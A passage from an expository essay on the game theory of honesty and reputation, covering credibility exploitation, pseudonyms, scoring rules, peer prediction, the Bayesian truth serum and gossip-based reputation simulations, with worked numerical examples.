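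### Credit built on small matters

An agent may also behave honestly to prepare for a lie. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, analysed an agent who must decide whether to trust another whose motives are uncertain. An agent becomes credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information, and Sobel worked out when it benefits from exploiting that credibility. Salonen and Wiberg write that an enemy has an incentive to behave like a friend, and that partnerships last until someone exploits the credibility they have built.

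Suppose a new scout is either a friend, who wants what the partner wants, or an enemy, who gains whatever the partner loses and loses whatever the partner gains. The partner thinks there is a 60% chance that the scout is a friend. They will meet three times, with stakes of 1, 3 and 10. Each time, the partner gains the stake if it relies on an honest report, loses the stake if it relies on a lie, and neither gains nor loses if it ignores the report. If the partner catches a lie, it ignores every later report.

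| When the enemy lies | First meeting | Second meeting | Third meeting | Enemy's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First meeting | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Second meeting | −1 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Third meeting | −1 | −3 | 10 | 6 |

The enemy therefore tells the truth at the first two meetings and lies at the third. The partner can work this out and will still rely on the third report, because a 60% chance of gaining 10 outweighs a 40% chance of losing 10. The two honest reports don't change the partner's confidence in the scout, because a friend and an enemy would both have given them.

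A record of honest reports helps the partner identify a friend only if some enemies would already have lied. Suppose the initial chance that a scout is a friend is 40%. If no enemy lied before the third meeting, that chance would still be 40%, so the partner would ignore the third report and enemies would gain nothing by waiting. In equilibrium, an enemy lies at the second meeting one time in three. A scout with two honest reports is then a friend with probability 50%, which is just high enough for the partner to rely on the third report some of the time.

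A clean record on low stakes is weak evidence of honesty on high stakes, whether the scout is an enemy or merely self-interested. If lies always come to light and d is 0.8, the future of the partnership is worth 0.8 × 3/0.2 = 12 to a self-interested scout. It will never lie to gain 4, but it will lie the first time it can gain 40. A thousand honest reports made when a lie would have gained 4 show only that the scout's d was at least 0.57, or that it dislikes lying.

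According to Bils, Judd and Smith (2024), agents in such models usually build trust early and then destroy it by exploiting it. In their own model, a spy with a secret source builds a reputation for ignorance by leaving the information unused for a while, which leads the target to act on its own information more openly.

One large lie ends the enemy's credibility here because a false report proves that the scout lied. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) showed that if scouts can also make honest mistakes, opportunists can deceive repeatedly without ever being fully found out.

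A partner can respond by controlling how fast the stakes grow. Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay (2020), in *Starting small to communicate*, studied this with the roles reversed: the sender's aims are known, but the receiver may be secretly biased towards a different outcome. A retailer, for example, may use a manufacturer's knowledge of demand to set prices that the manufacturer dislikes. When the possible conflict is large, the best arrangement for both sides starts with small decisions and moves to larger ones. A biased receiver behaves well at first in order to get good information later, when more is at stake. The stakes grow just fast enough to leave it indifferent between behaving well and cheating. Because a biased receiver sometimes cheats, each round of good behaviour is evidence that the receiver is not biased. The greater the possible conflict, the smaller the first stakes and the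 faster they grow. But a biased receiver that reaches the last and largest decision has no reason to behave well.

### New names

The threshold formula applies only if a liar cannot start again under a new identity. If it can, and its new partner trusts newcomers, it loses nothing when its lies are discovered and never does better by being honest. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick examined this problem in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001), prompted by online markets where users could change their names for free, which is just as easy for software agents.

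Their answer is that newcomers must go without some benefits at first. Suppose partners give a newcomer no help for its first few rounds. For a scout with a d of 0.9 whose lies always come to light, one round without help is a loss of 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, valued at the time it lies, which is less than the 4 it gains by lying. Two rounds are a loss of 2.7 + 2.43 = 5.13, enough to deter it. If only half of its lies come to light, deterring it takes four rounds.

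Honest newcomers have to wait just as long, because nobody can tell them apart from liars with new names. Friedman and Resnick found that no other arrangement does substantially better as long as names are free, so some distrust of newcomers is unavoidable. To reduce the harm, they suggested either an entry fee, which may exclude honest people who cannot afford it, or a trusted authority that gives each person one permanent name. The authority need not know which name belongs to whom, so people could remain anonymous and still have a reputation to lose.

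### Unequal power

The formula also assumes that the partner can do without the scout. Suppose the partner has no other scout and would help a known liar only slightly less than before, so that the scout loses 0.5 a round after being discovered instead of 3. Even if the partner discovers every lie, the threshold rises from 0.57 to 0.89. If the partner cannot reduce its help at all, the scout does better by lying, however patient it is. Reputation therefore does more to keep the weaker side honest, because the weaker side has more to lose if the stronger side leaves.

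A weak partner's position improves if it can find another scout, if a court can penalise the liar, or if the powerful agent needs many partners. A customer cheated by a large firm can do little alone, but the firm may lose later customers who learn what happened. Similarly, in Fudenberg and Levine's model, each opponent plays only once, and the long-lived player cares about its record only because later opponents can see it. Outside such models, later partners often have to rely on reports, which may be false.

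Powerful agents can also build reputations for things other than honesty. The chain store profits from being known for price wars, and a strong scout might profit from being known for punishing partners who complain. If both sides can build such reputations, they may fight for a long time. In a second model by Kreps and Wilson, the chain and a single rival are each unsure how tough the other is, and both may keep fighting at a loss in the hope that the other will give in first.

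### Honesty as a policy

In all these models, an ordinary agent is honest because it benefits from honesty, not because it values honesty itself, and it lies when the benefit disappears. The opportunist in the board's post behaves exactly like a reliable official for three terms, but he wants the same things in the first term as in the fifth. The scout with a d of 0.8 is no more reluctant to lie after a thousand honest rounds than at the start.

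Only the committed types stay honest whatever the temptation, and the models do not include an account of where such agents come from. The models do not even require that any exist, because the other agents behave well as long as their partners think commitment is possible. If a partner were sure that no scout was committed and knew which round was last, it would return to the backward reasoning.

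## Telling a lie from an honest mistake

Now suppose fog misleads the scout one time in ten. If nothing else ends the partnership first, a partner who leaves after any wrong report will leave an honest scout after ten rounds on average.

Mistakes also make honesty harder to sustain. An honest report keeps the partnership going with probability 0.9. A lie does so with probability 0.1, because a scout that is wrong about the food can name the right valley while trying to name the empty one. Lying therefore lowers the chance of keeping the partner by 0.8. A partnership that survives each round with probability 0.9 is worth v/(1 − 0.9d), so honesty pays when

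g ≤ 0.8dv/(1 − 0.9d).

With g at 4 and v at 3, this becomes 4 − 3.6d ≤ 2.4d, so d must be at least 0.67. The threshold is 0.57 for a scout that never makes mistakes and 0.8 for one that is right 80% of the time. At 70% it reaches 1, so no scout is patient enough.

A partner can forgive some wrong reports without giving the scout a reason to lie, if the scout is patient. Suppose d is 0.8, and the partner tosses a coin after each wrong report and leaves only if it lands heads. An honest partnership then lasts twenty rounds on average, and the scout gains nothing by lying. If the partner forgave any more often, the scout would gain by lying.

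### What a record can show

Consider a scout that sees well but lies at random a quarter of the time. It is right in 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70% of rounds, exactly as often as an honest scout with 70% accuracy. Other combinations give the same result:

| How often the scout's belief is right | How often it lies | How often its report is right |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30% | 70% |
| 90% | 25% | 70% |
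| 80% | 17% | 70% |
| 70% | never | 70% |

If mistakes and lies are independent from round to round, all four scouts are equally likely to produce any given sequence of right and wrong reports, so the partner could not tell which scout it has even after a million rounds. A reputation built on results therefore measures how reliable a scout is but not how honest it is.

A partner who only wants to know how far to trust the next report may not care whether past errors were lies or honest mistakes. The difference matters when the partner tries to improve the reports, because a larger penalty can stop a scout from lying but can't make it see better. (Developers who reward an AI system for correct answers face the same problem.) It also matters when the stakes rise, because a liar may then lie more often, while an honest scout's error rate will stay the same.

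To tell a lie from an honest mistake, the partner needs evidence other than the scout's record. It could test the scout's eyesight when the scout has nothing to gain by lying. A scout that is right 90% of the time in the test and 70% of the time elsewhere looks suspicious, although the fog may have been thinner during the test. A scout that expects the test can also make mistakes on purpose.

### Why good reputations fade

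Suppose the partner does know that an honest scout would be right 90% of the time. It is 99% sure its scout is honest, and it thinks a dishonest scout would lie a quarter of the time. One wrong report lowers its confidence only to 97%, so a scout with such a good reputation risks little by telling one lie. But after 50 rounds with 15 wrong reports, the partner's confidence is down to 4%.

Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004) proved in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* that when others observe an agent's behaviour only imperfectly, the agent cannot permanently keep a reputation for behaviour that would not be an equilibrium if they knew its type. Roughly, if an opportunist behaved like a committed type forever, its partners would become sure of what it would do next. They would then blame a bad result on chance, which would tempt the opportunist to cheat. Once it cheats often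 enough to profit, its record starts to differ from a committed type's, and its partners eventually learn that it is an opportunist.

The eventual fading of a reputation is compatible with Fudenberg and Levine's result that a patient agent can secure a high payoff, because the payoff is counted from the start and the reputation may take a long time to fade. It also does not rule out a lasting reputation for honesty where the partner's threat to leave would keep even a known opportunist honest.

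### When concern for reputation leads to lies

In the cases so far, concern for reputation has only favoured honesty, but it can also lead an adviser to lie when the truth would make her look bad.

Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, analysed an adviser who wants exactly what the person she advises wants. In one of his examples, an investor decides how much to put into a risky asset. The adviser may be unbiased, or she may be trying to get rid of stock and want the investor to buy whatever the facts are. Suppose that:

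- The asset is equally likely to do well or badly, and the adviser's information is right 90% of the time.
- The investor thinks there is a 50% chance that she is unbiased.
- An unbiased adviser reports what she believes, while a biased one always says "buy".

After seeing how the asset does, the investor revises his opinion of her:

| Advice | How the asset does | Chance that the adviser is unbiased |
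|---|---|---|
| Buy | well | 47% |
| Buy | badly | 9% |
| Don't buy | well or badly | 100% |

Saying "buy" damages an adviser's reputation even when she turns out to be right. So an unbiased adviser who believes the asset will do well must choose between helping the investor now and being believed next time. In Morris's model, the investor's loss is the square of the gap between what he invests and what he should have invested. With the numbers above, if a biased adviser would care equally about both decisions, the unbiased adviser gains by lying when the next decision is more than about 14 times as important as this one.

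Morris showed that if the next decision matters enough, the adviser conveys nothing about the current one. As unbiased advisers say "don't buy" more often, "buy" becomes more suspicious, so biased advisers have less to gain from saying it. This can happen even if the unbiased adviser cares about her reputation only because she wants the investor to follow her good advice later.

His title refers to a similar case. A social scientist who is not racist has concluded that affirmative action is a poor remedy for racism, but recommends it because a policymaker might otherwise think her racist and discount her advice on other matters.

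In the model, concern for reputation can also make biased advisers more careful, and it helps the investor find out who is biased, so he may be better or worse off overall. The result depends on the adviser's information being uncertain and impossible to prove. If she were always right, or could show afterwards what she had seen, enough concern for her reputation would keep her honest. An adviser who liked telling the truth, even when nobody believed her, would find it easier to distinguish herself from biased ones.

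Advisers may also want to look competent. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *Reputational cheap talk*, found that experts who want to seem well informed typically do not report their evidence truthfully, and can credibly convey only part of it. For example, suppose rain falls on one day in ten. A forecaster's private evidence is equally likely to be right 90% or 50% of the time, and nobody knows which. Today it points to rain, but because rain is rare, the chance of rain is still only 21%.

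If the public believes her report of her evidence, a correct report raises its estimate of the chance that she is skilled from 50% to 64%, while a wrong one lowers it to 17%. That estimate would average 26% if she reported "rain" and 54% if she reported "dry". She therefore does better to say that her evidence points to dry weather, and the public never learns that the chance of rain has doubled. If rain fell on half of all days, the same evidence would make rain 70% likely, and she would do better to report "rain".

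In a laboratory experiment described in *Looking into Crystal Balls*, Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani found that reports were more truthful when the outcome was more uncertain. Reports were also more truthful when the people judging the reporters assumed that the reporters always told the truth. In *Professional Advice*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (1999) found that when evidence can vary continuously in strength, an expert can convey at most which way the evidence points, not how strongly.

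The damage can be greater when the receiver can walk away. Suppose a mechanic knows whether a car needs a new engine or only a minor repair. Dishonest mechanics always recommend a new engine, so an honest one who wants to look honest may recommend the minor repair even when the car needs a new engine. Customers who expect this have no reason to visit either kind of mechanic. In *Bad Reputation*, Ely and Välimäki (2003) built a model in which a long-lived player's wish to look good destroys all the gains the parties could have made from dealing with each other. They also showed that the parties can avoid such losses if they all have long-run objectives.

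### Scoring reports against outcomes

If the outcome eventually becomes known, the partner can pay the scout using a proper scoring rule, a formula under which the scout expects to earn the most by reporting the probability it actually believes.

For example, the scout reports a probability p that the food is in the east. The partner pays it 1 − (1 − p)² if the food is there and 1 − p² if it is not. A scout that is 90% sure of the east can expect:

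| Reported chance of east | Payment if east | Payment if west | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| 90% (honest) | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.91 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 10% | 0.19 | 0.99 | 0.27 |

Any other report increases the scout's average loss by the square of its distance from the honest report. Unlike the deposit described earlier, the rule lets an honest scout say how sure it is and so limit its loss when it is wrong.

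The scout can also gain 4 by misleading the partner. If the partner goes to whichever valley the scout calls more likely, the smallest lie that works is to report just under 50% for the east instead of an honest 90%. This lowers the scout's payment by only about 0.4² = 0.16 on average, so the partner would have to multiply all the payments by 25 to offset the gain from lying. A scout that honestly reports 90% would then get 20 more when it is right than when it is wrong, a large gamble in a partnership worth 3 a round. A scout that dislikes risk might understate its confidence to reduce the gamble.

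Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, notes that when the payer checks reports against outcomes, honesty is a dominant strategy (the best one whatever other agents report). This holds even if the payer checks only some reports, as long as each has a chance of being checked. But the payment must still be worth something when the outcome arrives. When a firm can pay an expert only if it survives, she will report no risk of bankruptcy, because she goes unpaid after a bankruptcy whatever she reported.

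A scout could defeat the rule by colluding with whoever records the outcome. Two scouts can also collude against a partner who pays them both. Suppose one scout is 90% sure that the food is in the east valley and the other is 50% sure. If both report 70%, their combined payment is 0.08 higher than if they had reported honestly, whichever valley has the food. They can share this gain, and the partner never learns that one of them knew more.

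### Comparing reports with each other

Often nobody can check the outcome, or there is no objective outcome, as with the quality of a meal. A website could instead pay reviewers for agreeing with each other, but this would discourage them from reporting unusual opinions. In *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004) proposed peer prediction, a method that uses each reviewer's report to predict another's and pays the first reviewer according to how accurate the prediction is.

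In their example, half the products are high quality and half are low quality. Buyers have a good experience with 85% of high-quality products and 45% of low-quality ones. A buyer who has a bad experience should conclude that the product is probably low quality, but there is still a 54% chance that the next buyer will like it. If the website paid her for agreeing with the next buyer, she would say "good".

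Under peer prediction, she reports only her experience. The website works out how likely the next buyer is to say "good" or "bad" given her report, and her score is the natural logarithm of the probability of what the next buyer actually says. If her experience was bad and the next buyer is honest, her scores are:

| Her report | Predicted chance of "good" | Score if the next buyer says "good" | Score if "bad" | Average score |
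|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad (honest) | 54% | −0.62 | −0.77 | −0.69 |
| Good (a lie) | 71% | −0.34 | −1.24 | −0.75 |

Honesty pays because a false report leads the website to make a worse prediction. The website can add a constant to every score to make the payments positive.

The method assumes that the website knows how common each kind of product is and how often buyers like it, that buyers share these beliefs, and that they are neutral about risk. Honesty is an equilibrium but not a dominant strategy, because it is best only if the other buyers are honest. Another equilibrium is for everyone to say "good" whatever their experience, and each buyer then scores −0.34 every time, which is higher than the average of −0.63 when everyone is honest.

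Miller and colleagues suggest waiting until the reports are in, then choosing at random which ones to compare. They also suggest making the buyers fund each other's payments, so that they cannot all gain from colluding. Even with both measures, it is still an equilibrium for every buyer to say "good", and doing so saves them the effort of judging the product.

Larger payments can outweigh a bribe, but they also make collusion more tempting. If a seller offers a buyer a bribe worth 4 to say "good", the website would have to multiply the scores by about 60 to keep the buyer honest. At that scale, if all the buyers agreed to say "good", each would gain about 17 a round unless the payments were balanced.

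Lehmann describes an experiment by Gao and colleagues (2014) in which people repeatedly played a simple version of peer prediction. They soon coordinated on dishonest reports that paid more, and were less honest than a group that received a fixed payment. Collusion was unusually easy because the players saw every possible payoff and had many rounds to learn. Honest reports also took no effort, which favoured the fixed payment.

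### Rewarding surprisingly common answers

Peer prediction requires the website to know what buyers believed beforehand. Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, removed this requirement by asking each person for an answer and a prediction of how others will answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than the group predicted, even if only a minority gives it.

In *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, Weaver and Prelec (2013) use an example to explain why the serum rewards honesty. A survey asks people whether they have ever exaggerated their tax deductions. People who have done so tend to give higher estimates of how common it is than people who haven't. They therefore expect the group to underestimate it, which would make "yes" surprisingly common, meaning more common than the group predicted. People who have never done it likewise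 expect "no" to be surprisingly common. Because the method rewards surprisingly common answers, each person expects the honest answer to score best.

The score for an answer is the logarithm of its actual frequency divided by its average predicted frequency (a geometric mean). For the products above, if there are many buyers and all are honest, the scores are:

| Quality of the product | "Bad": actual and predicted | Score for "bad" | "Good": actual and predicted | Score for "good" |
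|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 15%, 31% | −0.73 | 85%, 68% | 0.22 |
| Low | 55%, 37% | 0.38 | 45%, 61% | −0.30 |

A buyer who had a bad experience thinks there is a 79% chance that the product is low quality. She can expect a score of 0.15 for saying "bad" and −0.19 for saying "good". Her prediction gets a separate score under a proper scoring rule.

The method assumes that people start with the same beliefs, which the surveyor need not know, and revise them correctly from their own experience. It also needs enough respondents that no single answer changes the frequencies much. Weaver and Prelec acknowledge that real surveys are unlikely to meet these conditions.

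Collusion can defeat this method too. If all buyers swapped "good" and "bad" in both their reports and their predictions, each would score the same as if they were all honest, because the formula doesn't depend on what the words mean. They could also all say "good" and predict that everyone else would. Each would then score zero, which is also the average when everyone is honest, because scores in the full system sum to zero.

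Weaver and Prelec tested the method by asking 133 people which of 72 names and terms they recognised, 24 of which were made up. Some participants were told that honest answers would raise their scores, and then competed for a bonus based on those scores. They claimed to recognise fewer of the made-up items than the control group did, but about as many of the real ones. This was true even when they also earned 10 cents for every item they claimed to know.

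Such results may come more from telling people that honesty pays than from the formula. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method" when people aren't told why honesty pays, and points out that it would work just as well without a formula if they believed the claim. In another of Weaver and Prelec's experiments, participants saw their scores but got no explanation, and they claimed fewer made-up items as the survey went on. Lehmann counts this as weak evidence for the formula itself. His review of more than 25 such methods found little evidence that they make reports more accurate.

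Comparing reports also requires several agents who have seen the same thing. A partner who relies on a single scout has no other report to compare with the scout's, unless other partners are willing to describe their own dealings with that scout.

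## Reputation through gossip, when the gossip may be false

A scout that will never meet its partner again still has a reason to be honest if the partner tells others how the scout behaved. *Gossip and reputation in everyday life* describes the general pattern, known as indirect reciprocity, in which A helps or harms B, C learns of it, and C then decides whether to help or harm A. C often learns of it through gossip, in which a sender, who may be lying, tells a receiver about a target who is absent or unaware of the conversation.

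### Helping those who help others

Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund's 1998 model repeatedly pairs a donor with a recipient at random. The donor can give up, say, 1 unit so that the recipient gains 5. The two may never meet again, so the donor cannot count on help in return. Under a rule called image scoring, agents gain a good reputation by helping and lose it by refusing, and donors help only recipients with a good reputation. Helping then leaves the donor better off if refusing would reduce the help it later receives by more than one fifth of an act. The same reasoning applies to a scout that gives up 4 by reporting honestly to a stranger.

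Image scoring gives agents a reason to help those who never help anyone. Suppose Ann meets Bob, who never helps. Under the rule, she should refuse him, but those who see her refuse will think worse of her. Refusing saves her 1 but may lose her 5 at her next meeting, so she does better to help him. If everyone does this, Bob loses nothing by being selfish. *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* cites later studies which found that image scoring cannot keep cooperation stable once agents sometimes fail to help when they mean to.

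Observers can avoid the flaw by considering whom the donor refused. Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa (2004) studied norms that take account of what the donor did, the recipient's reputation and the donor's own earlier reputation. If every reputation is either good or bad, there are 4,096 possible strategies. Only eight, now known as the "leading eight", keep cooperation stable. All eight approve of helping a good recipient and condemn refusing one, but they differ over how to treat bad recipients. Under stern judging, one of the eight, if Bob has a bad reputation, Ann earns a good one by refusing him and a bad one by helping him.

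### When observers disagree

Ohtsuki and Iwasa assumed that everyone always agrees about everyone's reputation. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* compares this to having a central authority assign the reputations. Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase have since worked out which norms are evolutionarily stable when agents make errors (*Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, 2025), but they also assume public, agreed-on reputations.

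If observers form their own opinions, one mistake can spread. Suppose everyone follows stern judging and has a good reputation, except that Cal wrongly thinks Dan is bad. When Ann helps Dan, the others approve, but Cal thinks she helped a bad agent and considers her bad as well. Anyone who helps Ann then looks bad to Cal. Cal also refuses to help Dan, so the others come to think Cal is bad.

Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, tested the leading eight under these conditions. In their main simulations, 50 players each had a 90% chance of seeing any interaction between others and a 5% chance of mistaking help for refusal or the reverse. Players tended to copy those with higher payoffs. Each norm competed separately with two simple strategies, always helping and always refusing. The results show how much of the time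 players used each strategy:

| Norm | Followed the norm | Always refused | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent standing | 89% | 11% | The norm usually prevailed |
| L1 (no common name) | 30% | 66% | Players who always helped displaced the norm, and refusers then displaced them |
| Staying | 24% | 70% | As for L1 |
| Judging | 50% | 50% | Followers thought everyone bad and never helped |
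| Four others, including stern judging | under 1% each | over 99% | Refusers could gain a good reputation by refusing each other |

Stern judging does well when reputations are public, but here its followers ended up judging others at random. Consistent standing is more forgiving because a donor with a bad reputation can regain a good one by helping a recipient whose reputation is also bad, whereas stern judging requires the donor to refuse. Even so, followers of consistent standing often refused to help each other by mistake, and cooperation rarely rose above 65% in any of the conditions tested.

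The observers in this model never talk to each other. Hilbe and colleagues suggest that norms which fail under private opinions might sustain full cooperation if people discussed what they had seen. They cite an experiment by Sommerfeld and colleagues (2007), *Gossip as an alternative for direct observation in games of indirect reciprocity*, as evidence that gossip can greatly change people's beliefs and align their behaviour even when they have all seen the same event. Gossip can therefore settle disagreements, and a lie would do so too if everyone believed it.

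### Why lies are worse than mistakes

Someone who hears that a scout lied cannot see what the gossiper believes, just as the scout's original partner could not see what the scout believed. False praise lets a liar find new victims, and false criticism keeps honest agents from working together.

Models often treat false gossip as random error at a fixed rate. Wu, Számadó and colleagues (2021), in *Honesty and dishonesty in gossip strategies*, object that lying is a strategy, so it becomes more common if it benefits the liar. They cite simulations in which lying could undermine cooperation even if few agents lied at the start. Schmid, Chatterjee and colleagues (2021), in *A unified framework of direct and indirect reciprocity*, describe two earlier studies in which agents could fake their own reputations or misrepresent those of others. When outside information became unreliable, players tended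 to ignore it and were left with only their own experience, which doesn't help them judge strangers.

### Shared stakes

A gossiper may be honest because it cares what happens to the listener, or gains when the listener does. In Wu and colleagues' model, the gossiper's payoff is

(stake in the listener × listener's payoff) + (stake in the target × target's payoff).

A gossiper has a positive stake in another agent if it benefits when that agent does well, and a negative stake if the two are rivals. The gossiper is honest if honesty gives it a higher total payoff than false gossip.

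Suppose a partner is deciding whether to work with an unfamiliar scout and believes whatever the gossiper tells it. Working with an honest scout is worth 3 to each of them. Working with a liar costs the partner 3 and gives the liar 7. Honest gossip about a liar therefore saves the partner 3 and costs the scout 7, while honest gossip about an honest scout gives both of them 3. The last two columns show what the gossiper gains by being honest, so a negative number means that it does better by lying:

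| Gossiper | Stake in the partner | Stake in the scout | Gain if the scout is a liar | Gain if the scout is honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's friend | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Friend of both | 0.5 | 0.5 | −2 | 3 |
| Scout's rival | 0 | −0.5 | 3.5 | −1.5 |
| Partner's rival | −0.5 | 0 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Stranger to both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The mutual friend always praises the scout, and the scout's rival always criticises it. A partner who knows about these ties should give little weight to either's opinion. Praise from the rival or criticism from the friend would be more convincing, because neither would gain by making it up.

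Wu and colleagues found that gossipers often don't need such calculations. A gossiper should be honest if honest gossip helps everyone in whom it has a positive stake and harms everyone in whom it has a negative one. It should lie if honest gossip would do the reverse in every case. It needs to know how large the stakes and payoffs are only in mixed cases, such as the friend of both with a lying scout. Errors in estimating them therefore matter mainly in mixed cases where honesty and lying would benefit the gossiper almost equally.

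Wu and colleagues knew of no study that had tested the model directly, but they report evidence that fits it. People are more likely to describe a cooperative person as a free rider if that person is their rival. Peters and Fonseca (2020) found that when honest gossip would have benefited the listener, people were more likely to lie to members of another group than to members of their own. Wu and colleagues add that a social norm of honesty might override such interests.

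The model shows when a gossiper wants to be honest, but not when a listener should believe it, because its listeners believe everything.

### Several sources

Listeners can also compare what different gossipers tell them. Suppose half of all scouts are honest, and each gossiper is right about a scout 70% of the time, independently of the others. The majority of three gossipers is then right 78% of the time, and the majority of five is right 84% of the time. If each gossiper is right only 40% of the time, the majority of three is right 35% of the time, so consulting more gossipers makes the majority less accurate.

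Agreement is also weak evidence if the gossipers have been talking to each other. If three independent gossipers all say that a scout is honest, the chance that they are right is 93%. If two of them are only repeating the first, it is still 70%, and a listener who thinks the three reports are independent will be far too confident. The scout's friends might also agree on a story in advance, as the buyers in the peer-prediction example could all agree to say "good".

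### A reputation as a gossiper

A gossiper may also be honest so that others will believe it later. The threshold from repeated partnerships applies here. Suppose that being believed is worth 1 a round to a gossiper, a lie about a rival gains it 2, and its d is 0.9. If listeners discover the lie, they never believe the gossiper again, and it loses 0.9/0.1 = 9. Honesty is then at least as good for the gossiper as lying if listeners discover at least 2/9 of such lies, or about 22%.

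False praise is likely to be discovered, because a listener who trusts a liar will probably be cheated and remember who recommended the liar. False criticism may go undetected, because a listener who avoids an honest agent never finds out that it was honest. The accused agent can deny the criticism, but the listener then has two conflicting reports and cannot verify either. Other gossipers could help the listener decide which report to believe, but only if the listener has some reason to trust them.

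### A simulation of gossip about honesty

*A Reputation Game Simulation* (Enßlin, Kainz and Bœhm, 2022) models a group in which every reputation depends on gossip. The agents talk only about how honest each of them is. An agent's reputation is how honest the others think it is, and the agents want theirs to be as high as possible because others give more weight to a speaker they trust.

In each round, every agent starts one conversation, choosing whom to talk to and which agent to talk about. Both participants give an opinion of that agent. Each agent has a fixed probability of being honest in any conversation. At the start, no agent knows anyone's probability, including its own. An agent learns about its own honesty by noticing when it lies and by hearing what others say about it.

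An agent's opinion of another consists of two numbers, roughly how many honest and how many dishonest statements it thinks the other has made. If it counts three honest statements and one lie, it estimates the other's honesty at (3 + 1)/(3 + 1 + 2) = 67%. With no information, its estimate is 50%. Because it keeps a separate opinion of each agent, it cannot remember a conclusion such as "one of these two is lying, but I don't know which".

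To judge a message, an ordinary agent considers:

- how honest it already thinks the speaker is
- whether the speaker blushed, which happens with one lie in ten and never with an honest statement
- whether the speaker said something about itself that was worse than the listener had believed, which the listener treats as an honest confession
- how far the message departs from its own opinion, compared with other recent messages.

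The listener then combines these signs into a probability that the message is honest. Suppose it thinks the speaker is honest 70% of the time, but the other evidence alone makes the message three times as likely to be a lie as an honest statement. The chance that the message is honest is 0.7/(0.7 + 0.3 × 3) = 44%. The listener uses this probability to weigh the message, and revises its opinion of both the speaker and the agent they discussed. "Smart" agents also compare the message with what the speaker seems to believe and with the lies the speaker usually tells.

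A liar takes what it thinks the listener already believes and changes it slightly, so that the lie sounds familiar. It exaggerates its own honesty and that of its friends, and disparages its enemies. Its friends are the agents that have recently spoken better of it than most others have.

### Who ends up trusted

The main simulations had three agents. Black was honest 97% of the time and cyan 80%. Red was mostly dishonest, although *A Reputation Game Simulation* gives its honesty as 27% in one place and 14% in another. Enßlin and colleagues ran each version 100 times, changing only red's strategy. Apart from the ordinary version, red lied in every conversation:

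| Red's strategy | What red did | Red's average reputation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Chose listeners and topics at random, and was sometimes honest | about 20% |
| Deceptive | Always lied | about 40% |
| Clever | Always lied, and tracked others' beliefs to fit its lies to them | about 40% |
| Dominant | As clever, but mostly praised itself to the most trusted agent | about 40% |
| Destructive | As clever, but attacked its enemies and never blushed | about 45% |
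| Manipulative | As clever, but flattered less trusted agents | the highest of all |

Red did better when it always lied than when it lied most of the time, because an ordinary red sometimes confessed. Dominant red's results varied most. It was ten times as likely as clever red, and twice as likely as manipulative red, to have a reputation above 95%. *Manipulative communication in humans and machines*, from the Max Planck Institute for Astrophysics, also reports that in some runs habitual liars came to believe they were honest because the agents they had convinced kept praising them.

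Black, the most honest agent, had an average reputation of only about 65% even when red was ordinary. Its reputation was often close to 93% but also often fell to about 33%. Enßlin and colleagues call this the Cassandra syndrome, after the prophetess in Greek myth whom nobody believed. An honest agent says what it thinks even when the group disagrees, so its statements surprise listeners, who take them for lies, while a liar repeats much of what listeners already believe.

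Another set of simulations tested whether listeners could protect each other. Red told three honest listeners 75 times that it was extremely honest. When the listeners could not talk to each other, the two who initially trusted Red least became more sceptical, but after five rounds they began to believe it more because hearing so many extreme claims had raised their idea of how surprising a message normally is. Red's reputation eventually fell again, but the most sceptical listener had been affected most.

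Honest sources are of little use to a listener who cannot tell that they are honest. When the listeners told each other honestly what they thought of red, two learned to trust each other and distrust red. The third lost their trust and came to believe red even more than it had when alone. When that listener was smart, it eventually recognised the propaganda and convinced the other two.

Enßlin and colleagues warn that the simulations are chaotic and that the results are possible scenarios, not proofs. Also, unlike a scout's partner, who can see whether the valley is empty, the simulated agents can't check what they hear against anything outside their conversations.

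### Fifty agents

In *Information and Agreement in the Reputation Game Simulation*, Kainz, Bœhm and colleagues (2022) extended the simulation to 50 ordinary agents, whose honesty ranged evenly from 0 to 100%. Agents could also address several listeners at once, and tended to talk to those they knew well or considered friends. Kainz and colleagues ran the simulation 100 times, for 300 rounds each time.

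Honest agents generally had worse reputations than they deserved, and dishonest agents had better ones, partly because most agents knew little about most others and so their estimates stayed near 50%. But the line between underrated and overrated agents fell at about 35% honesty, not 50%, so agents were too suspicious overall. Kainz and colleagues conclude that damaging others' reputations through gossip is easier than improving one's own by lying.

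Some very honest agents were again mistaken for habitual liars. At the other extreme, agents that almost never told the truth had better reputations than those that were honest about 8% of the time, because they hardly ever confessed. Agents at both extremes were also better informed than those in the middle. Others misjudged their beliefs, so lies aimed at them matched those beliefs poorly and were easier to detect.

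Agents that often talked to each other did much better. Most agents' reputations among agents they had talked to were within 10 percentage points of their actual honesty. This suggests that gossip works best in small circles, where listeners also have long experience with the gossipers.

In both versions of the simulation, agents cannot change how honest they are, and trusted agents gain only influence. The results therefore show that agents can disbelieve honest peers and trust liars, but they don't show whether honesty would spread or die out.

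## Why honesty might come to be valued for itself

Reputation gives an agent no reason to be honest when nobody will find out. Yet the argument from reputation assumes that selection left agents with a taste for honesty that holds even then, and several of the reputation models rely on committed agents with no explanation of their origin. An agent with this taste forgoes whatever it could gain from lies that would go undetected, so selection could have favoured the taste only if it brought a larger benefit.

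### A conscience as a commitment

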